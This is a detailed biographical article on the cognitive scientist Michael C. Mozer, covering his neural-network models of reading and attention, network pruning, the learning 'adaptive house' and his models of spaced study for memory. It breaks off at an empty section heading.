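# Michael C. Mozer: a career from San Diego connectionism to Google DeepMind

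## San Diego and Toronto: a neural network that reads several words at once

Michael C. Mozer is a cognitive scientist and machine-learning researcher who studies how people see, read and remember, and uses the findings to build neural networks. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego in 1987 and then was a postdoctoral fellow with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, according to a talk biography from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. He joined the University of Colorado Boulder in 1988, when few American universities had faculty working on neural networks, according to CU Connections' *Five questions for Michael Mozer*. He stayed for about three decades, and his work there included trimming neural networks and building a house that learned its occupants' habits. He then moved to Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind, where he has worked on AligNet, a method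 for training vision models to judge similarity as people do. He has also been program chair and general chair of NIPS, the neural-network conference now called NeurIPS, and chair of the Cognitive Science Society.

### Connectionism at San Diego

A neural network is a system of simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of its connections. Each unit has a number called its activity, which Mozer and Sitton (1998), in *Computational modeling of spatial attention*, liken to the average firing rate of a neuron. The unit computes its activity by multiplying the activity of each unit feeding into it by the weight of the connection between them and adding up the products. A fixed function, commonly 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), then maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. A unit excites another if the weight between them is positive and suppresses it if the weight is negative.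 The network represents its input as a pattern of activity over many units.

Training sets the weights, usually by back-propagation. This method starts with random weights and compares the network's output for each example with the correct output. It then passes the error backwards through the network and adjusts each connection's weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Mozer and Sitton credit the method to a 1986 publication by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams.

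David Rumelhart was then one of the leaders of a San Diego group that wanted to explain thinking in these terms. The approach is called connectionism, and the San Diego researchers called their version parallel distributed processing, or PDP. Its central text is the two-volume collection *Parallel distributed processing*, which Rumelhart and McClelland published in 1986 with the PDP Research Group at UCSD. Psychologists of the time mostly modeled the mind as a computer that applies explicit rules to symbols. In a PDP model, knowledge is stored in the connection weights, and intelligent behavior emerges from many simple units working at once, as Gureckis explains in a draft textbook chapter, *Parallel Distributed Processing*. More than 25 years after the two volumes appeared, Rogers and McClelland traced many of the field's current controversies to them. Hinton did postdoctoral work at San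 Diego before holding posts at Carnegie Mellon and Toronto, according to his University of Toronto biography.

Mozer was a graduate student at the time. Academic Tree's *Michael C. Mozer* lists the psychologist Donald Norman as his thesis adviser. In a 1983 technical report, three years before the PDP volumes, Mozer thanks Norman, James McClelland and Rumelhart for help with every phase of the research, and credits McClelland with most of the manipulations in the fourth experiment.

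### Letters that migrate

*Letter Migration in Word Perception* (Mozer, 1983) described the puzzle that the thesis would try to solve. Mozer showed 24 undergraduates pairs of four-letter words, such as LINE and LACE, for about a third of a second. A mask of random dots followed, and then a green bar marked the position of the word to report. People who should have reported LINE sometimes reported LANE or LICE, as if a letter had moved over from the neighboring word.

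Some of these errors could be guesses. To estimate how many, Mozer also showed LINE beside LOVE and counted how often people reported letters from whichever neighbor was absent. Apparent migrations made up 13.7% of responses and such guesses 5.6%, which leaves about 8.1% as true migrations. The true migration rate was 10.7% when the words were 2.5 character spaces apart and 5.5% when they were six apart. The evidence for this effect of distance was weaker than the evidence for migration itself, because the effect fell short of conventional significance in the analysis that generalized over people and words together.

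When people had to report both words, 10.7% of responses contained a copied letter and only 0.9% an exchange. For example, LINE might become LICE while LACE stayed the same. In a further experiment, the paired words had no letters in common, such as CAPE and MONK, and migrations almost disappeared. In Anne Treisman's feature-integration theory, features such as color and shape are not tied to particular objects when attention is elsewhere, and may be combined wrongly. If letters behaved the same way, the other letters around them should make no difference. Mozer concluded that the mixing happens at a higher level, where the codes for whole words interact.

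Later work supports the view that the errors are perceptual. In Mozer's procedure people had to divide their attention between two words, which might itself have caused the errors. *Letter migration errors reflect spatial pooling of orthographic information* instead placed irrelevant words on either side of a single target, and migrations still occurred at a similar rate.

### How MORSEL works

Mozer and Sitton argue that a visual system can mix up two words because recognizing everything at once involves too many possibilities. If a viewer knows *o* objects, and each can appear at any of *p* horizontal and *p* vertical positions, in *r* orientations and at *s* sizes, the system must allow for *o* × *p*² × *r* × *s* possibilities, perhaps 100 million. If it first fixes on one place, orientation and size, only the *o* objects remain, perhaps 10,000. A system with limited hardware has to share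 units between locations, and this sharing causes interference. Their small letter-recognition network made no errors on the single letters used in training, but on new combinations it missed 10% of the letters in pairs, 21% in threes and 37% in fours.

Mozer's 1987 thesis, *The perception of multiple objects*, presents MORSEL, a model of word reading and visual attention that starts from these limits. It has four components: modules that analyze different attributes of objects, a system that settles on one consistent interpretation, an attentional system, and a visual short-term memory.

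The module for letters and words is a network called BLIRNET. *On the Interaction of Selective Attention and Lexical Knowledge* (1990), which Mozer wrote with the neuropsychologist Marlene Behrmann, gives the fullest short account of it. The network's input is an artificial retina of 36 by 6 points, with detectors at each point for line segments at four angles and for line endings. Higher layers respond to more complex shapes over larger areas, and the top layer no longer encodes location. Each output unit stands for a cluster of three letters within a run of four places. The unit for MON becomes active for both MONEY and DIAMOND, wherever the word falls on the retina. Other clusters skip a place, as in MO_E, or include the blank space at the edge of a word. A five-letter word has 17 clusters, and the pattern over all of them represents the word.

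BLIRNET's output is noisy. MONEY may partly activate MOV as well as MON, and two words shown together activate two sets of clusters that are mixed together. The pull-out net, which has one unit for each cluster, sorts them out. Clusters that fit together in a string, such as MON and ONE, excite each other, while clusters that conflict, such as MON and MOV, inhibit each other. Other units represent known words and excite the clusters those words contain. Activity circulates through the net until one spelling dominates.

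By this scheme, LANE has 14 clusters. LINE activates six of them, including L_NE, and LACE adds four more, including LA_E. Ten of the 14 clusters are therefore active even though LANE was not displayed, and because LANE is a real word, it gets further support from the word units. CAPE and MONK activate only seven of the 14 clusters of CANE, six from CAPE and one from MONK. The process also doesn't remove the A from LACE, which fits the finding that letters are copied far more often than they are swapped.

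The attentional system reduces this confusion. It is a map of units, one for each point on the retina, and the activity of a unit sets the probability that features at its point pass on to BLIRNET. Features outside the attended region come through weakly, but they do come through. At each step a unit with activity *a* changes by

*e* + μ Σ(*n* − *a*) + θ(*a* − γ*m*)

where *e* is the input to that location, *n* runs over the activities of the eight neighboring units, *m* is the average over all active units, and μ, θ and γ are constants. The term in *e* draws attention to places where something is visible, or where the task directs it. The sum pulls each unit toward its neighbors, which keeps the attended region in one piece. The last term pushes units above the discounted average further up and the rest further down. Activity stays between 0 and 1, and the map settles on a single patch.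 Mozer and Sitton later replaced the map with four competing units, one for each quarter of the visual field. Given inputs of 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the unit with 0.7 rises to full activity and the other three shut down.

The visual short-term memory then stores the word's identity, taken from the pull-out net, together with its location, taken from the attention map. Attention moves to the next word and the process repeats, so for a display of PEA and BOY, the memory stores PEA on the left and BOY on the right.

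### Tests on healthy viewers

Because BLIRNET's output units ignore location, two copies of a letter activate much the same units as one copy. Mozer therefore predicted that people would miss repeated objects when they could not focus attention, and the experiments in his thesis confirmed this. This result is stronger evidence for the model than the migrations, which he had found before building it.

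The later, simpler attention network closely matched human response times on a standard test in which a cue tells people where a target is likely to appear. People detect the target in about 230 milliseconds after a correct cue, 260 with no cue and 300 after a misleading one. The model's times were 234, 256 and 301. Mozer and Sitton could adjust two constants when converting model steps into milliseconds, so fitting three numbers closely was not very hard, but the order of the conditions came from the model itself. The network matched people less well when the task was to tell two similar letters apart. Cues help people only modestly in that task, but they helped the model as much as they had in detection, and more than a week of adjusting parameters and response rules did not remove the mismatch.

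### Damaging the model

Mozer and Behrmann put MORSEL to a harder test by damaging it to simulate neglect dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. A patient may ignore the left page of a book, the first words of a line or the first letters of a word, even when the eyes register everything. Patients read a word better when it appears further to the right, which suggests a fault early in vision, before the brain has identified anything. But they also read real words much better than invented ones, which suggests a fault after identification. Psychologists had argued for nearly three decades over whether attention selects early or late, and the evidence from these patients seemed to support both views.

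Mozer and Behrmann simulated the injury solely by weakening the connections that carry visual features to the attention map, most severely at the far left and least at the far right. They left the recognition system intact. When the undamaged model sees two three-letter words, attention settles on the left word in 41.3% of trials and on the right word in 40.8%. In the damaged model, it settles on the right word alone in 76.2% of trials and hardly ever on the left word. Patients show the same pattern, known as extinction. They can report a word on the left when it appears alone, but fail to report it when another appears on the right.

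The pull-out net accounts for the seemingly late effects. When attention covers only the last three letters of PARISH, the clusters for the other letters are weakly active. The word units often restore the whole word, though sometimes the result is POLISH or RADISH. For a set of six-letter words, attention covered the full word in only 8% of trials, yet the model read 49% correctly. Moving the words two letter positions to the right raised accuracy to 79%. Invented words have no word units to restore them. PEANUT is a different case because NUT is itself a word, so the net can settle on it alone.

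| Test | Patients | Damaged MORSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Words like PEANUT read correctly, near the center / further right | 43% / 79% | 39% / 75% |
| PEANUT-type words reduced to the right part (NUT), near the center | 39% | 32% |
| PARISH-type words reduced to the right part (ISH), near the center | 4% | 0% |
| Real words / invented words read correctly | 66% / 5% | 39% / 7% |
| Left word reported, COW BOY / SUN FLY | 28% / 12% | 14.1% / 2.8% |

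In the last row, patients report COW more often when it can join BOY to make a compound. Meaning does not steer attention in the model, though the result looks as if it did. Attention picks BOY, but the faint remains of COW are enough for the word units to restore COWBOY. The model's percentages come close to the patients' only if it also shifts attention leftward on a tenth of trials, a figure Mozer and Behrmann simply assumed. With that shift, the percentages become 24.1% and 12.8%.

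The model's match with the patient results is closer to a prediction than to a fit after the fact, because the model already existed, apart from small extensions, and had been built to explain healthy perception. However, Mozer and Behrmann did not run BLIRNET itself in these simulations. They used a simpler procedure that imitates its output, since the working version recognized only about 600 of the roughly 6,500 clusters that most English words require. They acknowledged that the details were unimportant and said they believed "the nuts and bolts are wrong". They defended a combination of early selection by location, partial processing of whatever attention leaves out, and a later clean-up that uses knowledge of words. Any model with those properties should match the results as well. In the model, a single injury causes both neglect and extinction, and a milder version of it leaves extinction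 with very little neglect, a pattern also seen in recovering patients. No data on reading contradicted this, but studies of neglect in other tasks had found a double dissociation: some patients showed extinction without neglect, and others neglect without extinction. The second group is hard to explain with a single injury. Behrmann, Moscovitch and Mozer (1991) returned to healthy readers for the comparison in *Directing attention to words and nonwords in normal subjects*.

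### Places or objects

MORSEL's spotlight selects a region of the visual field, but people also attend to objects. Some patients seem to neglect the left side of an object wherever it appears, and a map of retinal locations does not represent an object's own left side. Mozer and Behrmann accepted that their attention map was therefore incomplete, and that effects tied to objects or to the surrounding room would need other mechanisms.

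Their partial answer was that because the damage grows steadily toward the left, the left end of any word gets weaker input than its right end, whatever the word's position or length. Neglect that seems to follow the object can therefore come from damage that depends only on retinal position. When words are printed upside down, patients neglect the letters on the viewer's left, which are now the end of the word, as the retinal account predicts. Mozer returned to the question in *Do Visual Attention and Perception Require Multiple Reference Frames?* (1999), using a computational model of neglect.

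The retinal gradient cannot explain everything, however. In later experiments with Behrmann and Richard Zemel, Mozer confirmed that healthy people report two features more easily when both belong to one object than when they belong to two. Within limits, the advantage held even when part of the object was hidden. Their proposed mechanism first groups features that have gone together in past experience, then favors the whole group in later processing. Attention still acts as a gate in this account, but location alone no longer decides what passes through it.

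### Toronto and TRAFFIC

Academic Tree dates Mozer's fellowship under Hinton to 1987–1988. *TRAFFIC*, a later paper by Zemel, Mozer and Hinton on object recognition, appeared at the 1989 NIPS conference, by which time Mozer was in Colorado. Whereas BLIRNET recognizes a word anywhere by discarding its position as information moves up the network, TRAFFIC (loosely, "transforming feature instances") keeps exact position, orientation and size at every level and uses them as evidence.

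The idea rests on a fact about rigid objects. If one knows where a car's wheel is, how far it is turned and how large it looks, one can work out where the whole car must be. TRAFFIC describes each feature by four numbers: its coordinates *x* and *y*, and two further values, *c* and *s*, which are its scale multiplied by the cosine and by the sine of its angle. If the object's center lies at the fixed point (*u*, *v*) as measured from the feature, then the feature predicts that the center is at

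*x* + *cu* + *sv* horizontally, and *y* − *su* + *cv* vertically.

A feature at (3, 2), at normal size and unrotated, has *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. If the object's center is at (2, 1) relative to the feature, the predicted center is (5, 3). If the feature turns by a right angle, so that *c* = 0 and *s* = 1, the prediction moves to (4, 0). Because *u* and *v* never change for a given feature and object, they can serve directly as connection weights, and the network computes the prediction as a weighted sum. Two similar formulas give the object's angle and size.

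Every feature of an object should predict the same position, angle and size for that object. TRAFFIC averages the predictions, and its confidence that the object is present rises when they agree. If the features are all present but wrongly arranged, their predictions conflict and the confidence falls. TRAFFIC combines simple features into more complex ones over several layers, so many objects can share the same parts.

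Zemel and his co-authors tested the network on eight constellations, which are hard to recognize because nothing in the sky marks where a constellation begins or which way up it is. The input features were triangles of stars. After training on four views of each constellation, the network did as well on two unfamiliar views as on the training images, and in most runs it also gave the correct position and orientation. When the team added random noise to the features' positions and angles, the network's confidence fell in proportion to the noise. The trials were small, and each image contained only one target constellation. The design should in principle let the network recognize several objects in parallel, the problem Mozer had brought from San Diego, but the team was still testing that when they published.

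## Boulder: trimming neural networks and building a house that learns

At Boulder, Mozer worked in both the Department of Computer Science and the Institute of Cognitive Science. He is now an emeritus professor there, according to the university. Boulder was strong in neural networks early on, but other researchers in the area left, Mozer told CU Connections, and for many years he had trouble convincing his colleagues that the subject was worth studying. He calls deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems, "just a modern rebranding of neural nets" and credits its success to faster computers and bigger data sets. The rebranding claim is largely true of back-propagation and layered networks, but less true of newer designs such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

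### Trimming a network

One of Mozer's first collaborators at Boulder was Paul Smolensky, who had also belonged to the San Diego PDP group. In *Skeletonization*, a paper for the 1988 NIPS conference, they wrote that anyone who looks inside a trained network sees only "a big pile of goo". *Skeletonization* described a way to find and remove the units a network can do without. A smaller network is easier to summarize with a rule. It should also cope better with new examples, because a network with many spare units can fit its training examples in many ways, most of which will not work on new ones.

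Large connection weights are a poor guide to a unit's importance. Their effects may cancel out, or the units they feed may already be near their maximum. Mozer and Smolensky instead defined the relevance of unit *i* by what happens when it is gone:

ρᵢ = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*)

where *E* is the network's error on the training examples. If the error is 2 with the unit and 10 without it, the unit's relevance is 8. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit, so a network with 100 units and 1,000 examples would need 100,000 presentations.

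To avoid this cost, Mozer and Smolensky imagined a coefficient α on each unit that scales the activity it passes on. The activity of unit *j* is then

*o*ⱼ = *f*(Σ *w*ⱼᵢ αᵢ *o*ᵢ)

where *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from unit *i* to unit *j*, and *f* is the function that keeps activity within fixed limits. A unit with α = 1 is an ordinary unit, and a unit with α = 0 might as well not exist. Relevance is therefore the error at α = 0 minus the error at α = 1. If the error changes roughly in a straight line between those two points, its slope at α = 1 is enough to estimate the difference:

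ρᵢ ≈ −∂*E*/∂αᵢ, measured at αᵢ = 1

For instance, if lowering α from 1 to 0.99 would raise the error by 0.005, the estimated relevance is 0.5. A backward pass much like back-propagation computes the slope for every unit at once, without changing α. Because the slope fluctuates during training, Mozer and Smolensky used a running average, with 80% of the weight on the previous estimate and 20% on the new one.

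The estimate can be far off in size. In a test with four inputs, only one of which the network needed, removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the estimate was 0.46. The estimates for the other three inputs were all within 0.03 of zero, though, and the method only uses the estimates to find the unit that ranks lowest. The connection weights were more misleading than the estimates. The second input had a weight of 1.23, against 3.15 for the first, only because it was correlated with the right answer.

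Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks with the squared error, which back-propagation normally reduces, but measured relevance with the absolute error. The squared error flattens out as the output nears its target, so units that handle well-learned cases look unimportant. They showed this with a network whose output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One unit learned the A-and-B rule, which by itself gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right, and another learned the exception. With squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception, even though the rule matters more. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

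The full procedure trains the network, removes the least relevant unit, retrains, and repeats until the network reaches a size chosen in advance. The clearest test used drawings of trains, each described by seven features, and the network had to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Two features are enough, either a long car and a triangular load or an open car and white wheels. A network trained in the ordinary way used nearly all the features, because six of the seven were partly correlated with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the seven inputs to two, and in all 100 runs the remaining inputs were one of the two sufficient pairs. Seven features make 21 possible pairs, so random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time. Other trimming methods they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

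Trimming also made learning more reliable. In one task, the network had to copy one of four inputs to its output, and two other inputs specified which one. Networks that started with four hidden units, the units between input and output, failed in 17% of runs, while those that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. The trimmed networks also needed slightly less training in total, a median of 45 passes through the examples instead of 52. On random pairs of inputs and outputs, trimming cut failures from 17% to 8.3%, although on one of the ten training sets it raised them from 38% to 55%.

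These tasks were tiny, and the tests measured how well the networks learned their training examples. They did not show that smaller networks do better on new examples, which was a main reason for trimming. Yann LeCun had independently developed a similar method that removes individual connections instead of whole units. The general technique is now called pruning, and engineers use it mainly to reduce the memory and computation that large networks need.

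In the early 1990s, Mozer kept looking for rules inside neural networks, in papers with Smolensky, Clayton McMillan and others. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, also lists his 1990s work on composing music, the usefulness of consciousness, and predicting which customers would leave a wireless company. His best-known project of the decade was a house that learns.

### The adaptive house

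In the 1990s Mozer turned his own home into an experiment. It was a former three-room schoolhouse, built in 1905 for the children of the mining town of Marshall, near Boulder. *The Neural Network House* describes a 1992 renovation that added nearly five miles of cable for collecting sensor data. More than 75 sensors recorded conditions including temperature, light, sound, motion and the state of doors and windows. A computer could control 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the water heater, the gas furnace and two electric space heaters.

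Companies had promised computerized homes since the 1940s, but someone had to program them, and reprogram them whenever the household's habits changed. Many people found it too much trouble even to program a thermostat for different times of day. Mozer's system, ACHE (adaptive control of home environments), instead learned from what the occupants did. If someone turned up a light or the heat, ACHE treated that as evidence that its own setting had been wrong.

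Copying the occupants' choices would not have been enough, because then the system would ignore the price of energy. ACHE instead tried to minimize the expected average, over time, of

*d*(*x*ₜ) + *e*(*u*ₜ)

where *d* is the cost of discomfort in the current state of the house, *x*ₜ, and *e* is the cost of the energy that the current control decision, *u*ₜ, uses. Both are in dollars. Mozer explored two ways to put a price on discomfort. One estimated how much work a person would lose in an uncomfortable house, and the other adjusted the price over several months according to how much the occupants were willing to pay for gas and electricity.

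ACHE had to track which rooms were occupied. Motion detectors alone could miss a person reading on a couch, so the system treated a room as occupied until it detected motion in an adjacent room that had been empty. Neural networks then predicted things such as when people would come home, how much hot water they would use and which room they would enter next. One part of ACHE used these predictions to choose a target temperature or light level, and another worked out which devices should produce it. Mozer separated the two so that the system would not have to relearn how the furnace worked if the occupants' preferences changed.

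### When to turn on the furnace

Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier described the heating controller in *The Neurothermostat*. A house takes time to warm up, so the controller had to predict whether anyone would be home. Its predictor combined a table, indexed by time of day and current occupancy, with a neural network that learned what the table missed. The network's inputs included the day of the week, how much of the past one, three and six hours someone had been home, and how often someone had been home at about the same time on recent days.

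Every ten minutes, the controller considered all 4,096 possible sequences of twelve on-or-off decisions for the next two hours. It calculated the expected cost of each sequence and carried out the first decision of the one with the lowest expected cost. This method searches using predictive models, whereas ACHE controlled the lights with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the costs or rewards of its own actions.

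An illustrative example shows how the costs trade off. The formulas and constants come from the paper, but the starting temperature and the probabilities are made up. Suppose the house is at 18°C and the outdoor temperature is 0°C. In the team's model of the house, ten minutes with the furnace on raises the temperature to 18.8°C and costs 11.9 cents in gas. With the furnace off, the temperature falls to 17.5°C. Occupants are comfortable between 21.5°C and 23.5°C, and outside that range the cost of ten minutes' discomfort, in dollars, is

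28*L* × (10/1440) × *g*²/25

where *g* is the number of degrees outside the range, $28 is the occupant's hourly pay, and *L* is the number of hours of work lost in a full day at *g* = 5. If *L* is 3, ten minutes at 17.5°C costs an occupant 37.3 cents and ten minutes at 18.8°C costs 16.6 cents. An empty house has no discomfort cost, so the controller multiplies these figures by the probability that someone is home:

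| Chance that someone is home | Expected cost, furnace off | Expected cost, furnace on |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29.9 cents | 13.3 + 11.9 = 25.2 cents |
| 30% | 11.2 cents | 5.0 + 11.9 = 16.9 cents |

The furnace is worth running in the first case but not in the second. The real controller adds up these costs over two hours. The house holds its heat, so warmth produced now also reduces discomfort later, which can make it worth turning on the furnace before anyone arrives.

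Mozer and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, using records of when the house's only resident was home during the eight months from September 1994. They trained the predictor on five months of data and tested it on the next month, and did this three times. They compared the controller with three simpler policies: keeping the house at a constant 22.5°C, lowering the temperature to 18°C whenever the house was empty, and using a timer set to the resident's average departure and return times.

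| Policy | Daily cost, *L* = 1 | Daily cost, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Lower when empty | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timer | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The Neurothermostat cost about 10% less than the best alternative in each column. The timer did worst in both, even though it used the resident's actual average schedule for each day of the week. These costs include discomfort, so the 10% is not a saving on the gas bill. Mozer and colleagues pointed out that anyone who only wants to save energy can shut off the furnace. The simulation favored the controller because it assumed that the outdoor temperature was always 0°C and that the controller's model of the house was exact, which left only the resident's movements uncertain.

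People often told the team that their lives were too irregular to predict. In tests on artificial schedules, the controller beat all three alternatives at every level of irregularity, although the predictions got much worse as the schedules became less regular. The predictor's error rose from 0.02 for a perfectly regular schedule to 0.74 for the most irregular one, on a scale where 1 is the error from assuming that nothing will change. Even weak patterns helped, such as the fact that someone who is out at 3 a.m. will probably still be out at 4 a.m.

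### Learning to set the lights

Unlike the heating controller, the lighting controller ran in the house itself. Each of the 22 banks of lights had 16 brightness levels, and Mozer thought it would be difficult to build an explicit model of what the occupants liked, so the controller used Q-learning. This form of reinforcement learning keeps an estimate, *Q*(*x*, *u*), of the lowest cost to expect after taking action *u* in state *x*. After each action, it moves the estimate part of the way toward the cost that followed. It usually chooses the action with the lowest estimate but sometimes tries another.

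At first, the controller left the lights off when someone entered a room. If the person turned on a light, the controller recorded this as discomfort and used the lowest brightness on the next visit. If the person turned the light up again, it used a higher level the time after that. Training took three or four visits. From then on, the controller occasionally tried a dimmer setting, and if nobody objected, it eventually adopted that setting.

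Timing was harder. The lights had to respond within a fraction of a second, but if the controller made a new decision every 200 milliseconds, it would be difficult to tell which of thousands of decisions had led a person to reach for the switch. In *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues described how the controller instead made a decision only when something important happened, such as a person entering a room or the daylight changing. Each decision also replaced the previous one, so the controller did not have to consider a decision's long-term effects.

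The equipment was also slow, so people could enter a room before the lights came on. The team added a neural network that predicted, four times a second, which of eight zones someone would enter within the next two seconds. It used recent motion, sounds, door movements, the time of day, and which zones people were in and for how long. The system saved each case in which the network missed an entry or predicted one that did not happen, and retrained the network after every 200 new examples.

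The controller's costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, one cent for each light a person had to adjust, and a tenth of a cent for each light it failed to turn on in time or turned on needlessly. The team logged about three months of events that occurred between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. and tracked the energy and discomfort costs, which were fractions of a cent per event. They reported no comparison with ordinary switches or motion-activated lights, so these results do not show how much the learning helped.

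### What the house taught its builders

In the lecture slides *The Adaptive House*, Mozer, Dodier and colleagues asked whether such a complicated system was justified, or whether simple rules would do 99% of the job. In the heating simulations, which partly answer this question, the best simple rule cost about 11% more than the Neurothermostat, but which rule was best depended on how much the occupant valued comfort.

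In the later *Lessons* slides, Mozer and colleagues concluded that even the prototype was "on balance a win". One of their lessons was to hide the interface. As a contrasting example, they described a man in Idaho who kept pressing his lighting system's "all off" button by mistake, until the installers made it require two presses. ACHE needed no special commands, because it learned from people's ordinary use of lights and thermostats. But the team also saw value in helping people make decisions by telling them, for example, what would happen if they turned up the thermostat. Living with the system every day forced them to solve problems that a demonstration would not have raised, such as how to make it work well before it had learned anything.

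Mozer told CU Connections that the experiment ended when a lightning storm destroyed most of the electronics. He also said that the heating system was more intelligent than the Nest, a learning thermostat that went on sale in 2011, and worked much better. In its published tests, the team compared the Neurothermostat only with fixed policies, and only in simulation, so the claim rests on Mozer's own judgment. The Neurothermostat paper appeared at the 1996 NIPS conference, 15 years before the Nest went on sale.

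### Honors and offices

In 1990 Mozer received a Presidential Young Investigator Award from the US National Science Foundation. Academic Tree lists the grant as running from 1990 to 1997, for work on connectionist models of the mind, especially of attention. According to UCSD (1990), these awards were meant to keep promising young scientists in universities and were worth up to $100,000 a year for five years, combining federal money and matching industry funds.

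Mozer and Smolensky also obtained a grant from the foundation for the 1993 Connectionist Models Summer School in Boulder. The plan was for about 20 researchers to teach 65 graduate students from June 21 to July 3. Mozer, Smolensky and colleagues collected papers from the event in *Proceedings of the 1993 Connectionist Models Summer School*. The contributors Routledge lists include Zoubin Ghahramani; Rich Caruana, who wrote on training one network to do several tasks at once; and Robert Dodier, who worked on the adaptive house. Another contributor, Randall O'Reilly, later joined Mozer at Boulder in a project on working memory.

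Mozer was program chair of NIPS in 1995, according to the call for papers that John Lazzaro, the conference's treasurer, posted online. He was general chair in 1996 (Lazzaro, *NIPS\*96 Call for Papers/Workshops*). By 2019 he was secretary of the foundation that runs the conference (NeurIPS, *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2019*), and he still holds the post (NeurIPS, *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Board 2026*).

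Mozer chaired the Cognitive Science Society in 2006–07, according to the University of California, Merced's *2010 Distinguished Cognitive Scientist* (2010). He is also a fellow of the society, an honor for sustained excellence and influence in research. The society's *Society Fellows* lists him with Behrmann, Hinton, Norman and Smolensky. In 2010, the UC Merced faculty gave him their Distinguished Cognitive Scientist Award. His award lecture that March was about using models of the mind to improve human learning and memory, which had by then become a major part of his research. His group won the best paper award at the 2016 Educational Data Mining conference, according to the Institute of Cognitive Science's *Mike Mozer's Group Receives Best Paper at EDM* (2016).

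## Boulder: using models of memory to help people learn

Mozer calls this research human optimization. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Research and Teaching Interests* page, the term means developing software that improves how people learn, remember and make decisions. The software uses a model of a person's mind to choose what to show that person next. In the interview with CU Connections, Mozer compared this to online shopping sites, which use data on many customers' purchases to recommend products to one customer. Mozer's software chooses study material in the same way, but it also draws on psychological theories of how people think and remember.

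Mozer thinks people need the help because their attention and willpower lapse and because they have poor intuitions about their own minds. He pointed out, for example, that there is no solid evidence that the many people who consider themselves visual or auditory learners learn better from lessons in that style. People are also bad at judging when to review what they have learned, and most of Mozer's work on human optimization has dealt with that problem.

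### How long to wait before studying again

People forget material more slowly when they spread their study over time than when they study in one sitting. Psychologists have known about this spacing effect since the 19th century, but most of their experiments lasted only minutes, so psychologists could not use them to advise a student when to review for an exam months away. Harold Pashler, a psychologist at UCSD, and Nicholas Cepeda, who worked at UCSD and York University in Toronto, ran much longer experiments. Mozer collaborated with them, and the National Science Foundation supported the work, according to Grantome.

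*Optimizing Distributed Practice* (Cepeda, Coburn and colleagues, 2009), which Mozer co-authored, reported two of these experiments. In the first, 182 students learned the English for 40 Swahili words, studied them again after a gap of between five minutes and 14 days, and took a test ten days later. A one-day gap worked best, with recall 34% higher than after a five-minute gap. In the second, 161 students learned obscure facts and the names of unfamiliar objects, and took the test six months after their second session. The best gap was 28 days, with recall 151% higher than after a 20-minute gap.

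Waiting too long did much less harm than returning too soon. Recall fell by 11% between the best gap and the longest one in the first experiment and by 23% in the second, and neither drop was statistically significant. The two experiments also used different materials and procedures, which could help explain why the best gap was longer when the test came later.

A larger online study, in which Mozer was not involved, removed that doubt by teaching everyone the same 32 trivia facts. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) assigned 1,354 people to 26 combinations of gap and test delay. They estimated that the best gap was about 3 days for a test one week after the second session, 8 days for a test after 35 days, 12 days after 70, and 27 days after 350. The best gap grew with the delay but shrank as a share of it, from 43% to 8%.

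### The multiscale context model

These results are averages for particular facts, and the best gap probably depends on the material. Finding it by experiment every time would be slow, and with more than two study sessions there are too many schedules to try. In *Predicting the Optimal Spacing of Study*, presented at the 2009 NIPS conference, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues proposed measuring how quickly people forget the material after one session, then using a model to predict what they will remember after two or more.

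Their multiscale context model, or MCM, treats a memory as a set of traces that fade at different speeds. When a person studies an item again, each trace grows by

ε(1 − *s*)

where *s* is the weighted average strength of that trace and all the faster ones. The constant ε is 1 if the person could not recall the item at the start of the session and 9 if the person could. A slow trace therefore grows most when the faster traces have already faded. Studying again immediately adds nothing, because the fast traces are still at full strength. After a very long gap, the slow traces have faded too, and there is less left to build on.

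An example with made-up decay rates shows how this produces a best gap. Suppose a memory has three traces, with half-lives of 1, 10 and 100 days, that contribute to recall with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first session sets all three to 1. Five days later, they have fallen to 0.03, 0.71 and 0.97. The person then studies the item again. For simplicity, ε stays at 1.

The fast trace returns to 1. The weighted average of the fast and medium traces is 0.28, so the medium trace grows by 0.72, to about 1.4. The average of all three is 0.42, so the slow trace grows by 0.58, to about 1.5. After ten more days of decay, the chance of recall is

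0.5 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.50

The same calculation for other gaps and a later test gives:

| Gap between sessions | Recall 10 days after the second session | Recall 100 days after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 10.0% |
| 5 days | 50% | 15.5% |
| 20 days | 48% | 16.2% |
| 60 days | 44% | 15.3% |

Of these gaps, five days is best for the earlier test and 20 days for the later one. After 100 days almost nothing remains of the fast and medium traces, so recall depends on the slow trace. The slow trace gains more from the second session if the medium trace has faded by then.

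The full model has 100 traces. People forget quickly at first and then more and more slowly, and a mixture of many decay rates reproduces that curve. Four numbers determine all the rates and weights, and Mozer and his co-authors chose them to fit what people remembered at the start of the second session. They then predicted seven curves of final recall against gap, three from the experiments Mozer had worked on and four from the online study. The predicted best gaps agreed with the data for all seven. The predicted levels of recall were mostly close too, but were about 20% too low for the names of objects.

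Mozer and colleagues called these predictions free of adjustable parameters. That is a slight overstatement, because they had set ε to 9 by hand to fit the Swahili experiment, so the other six curves are the better test. A rival model, with six parameters fitted directly to the online study's final results, still did not show the best gap growing with the delay.

### A semester of Spanish

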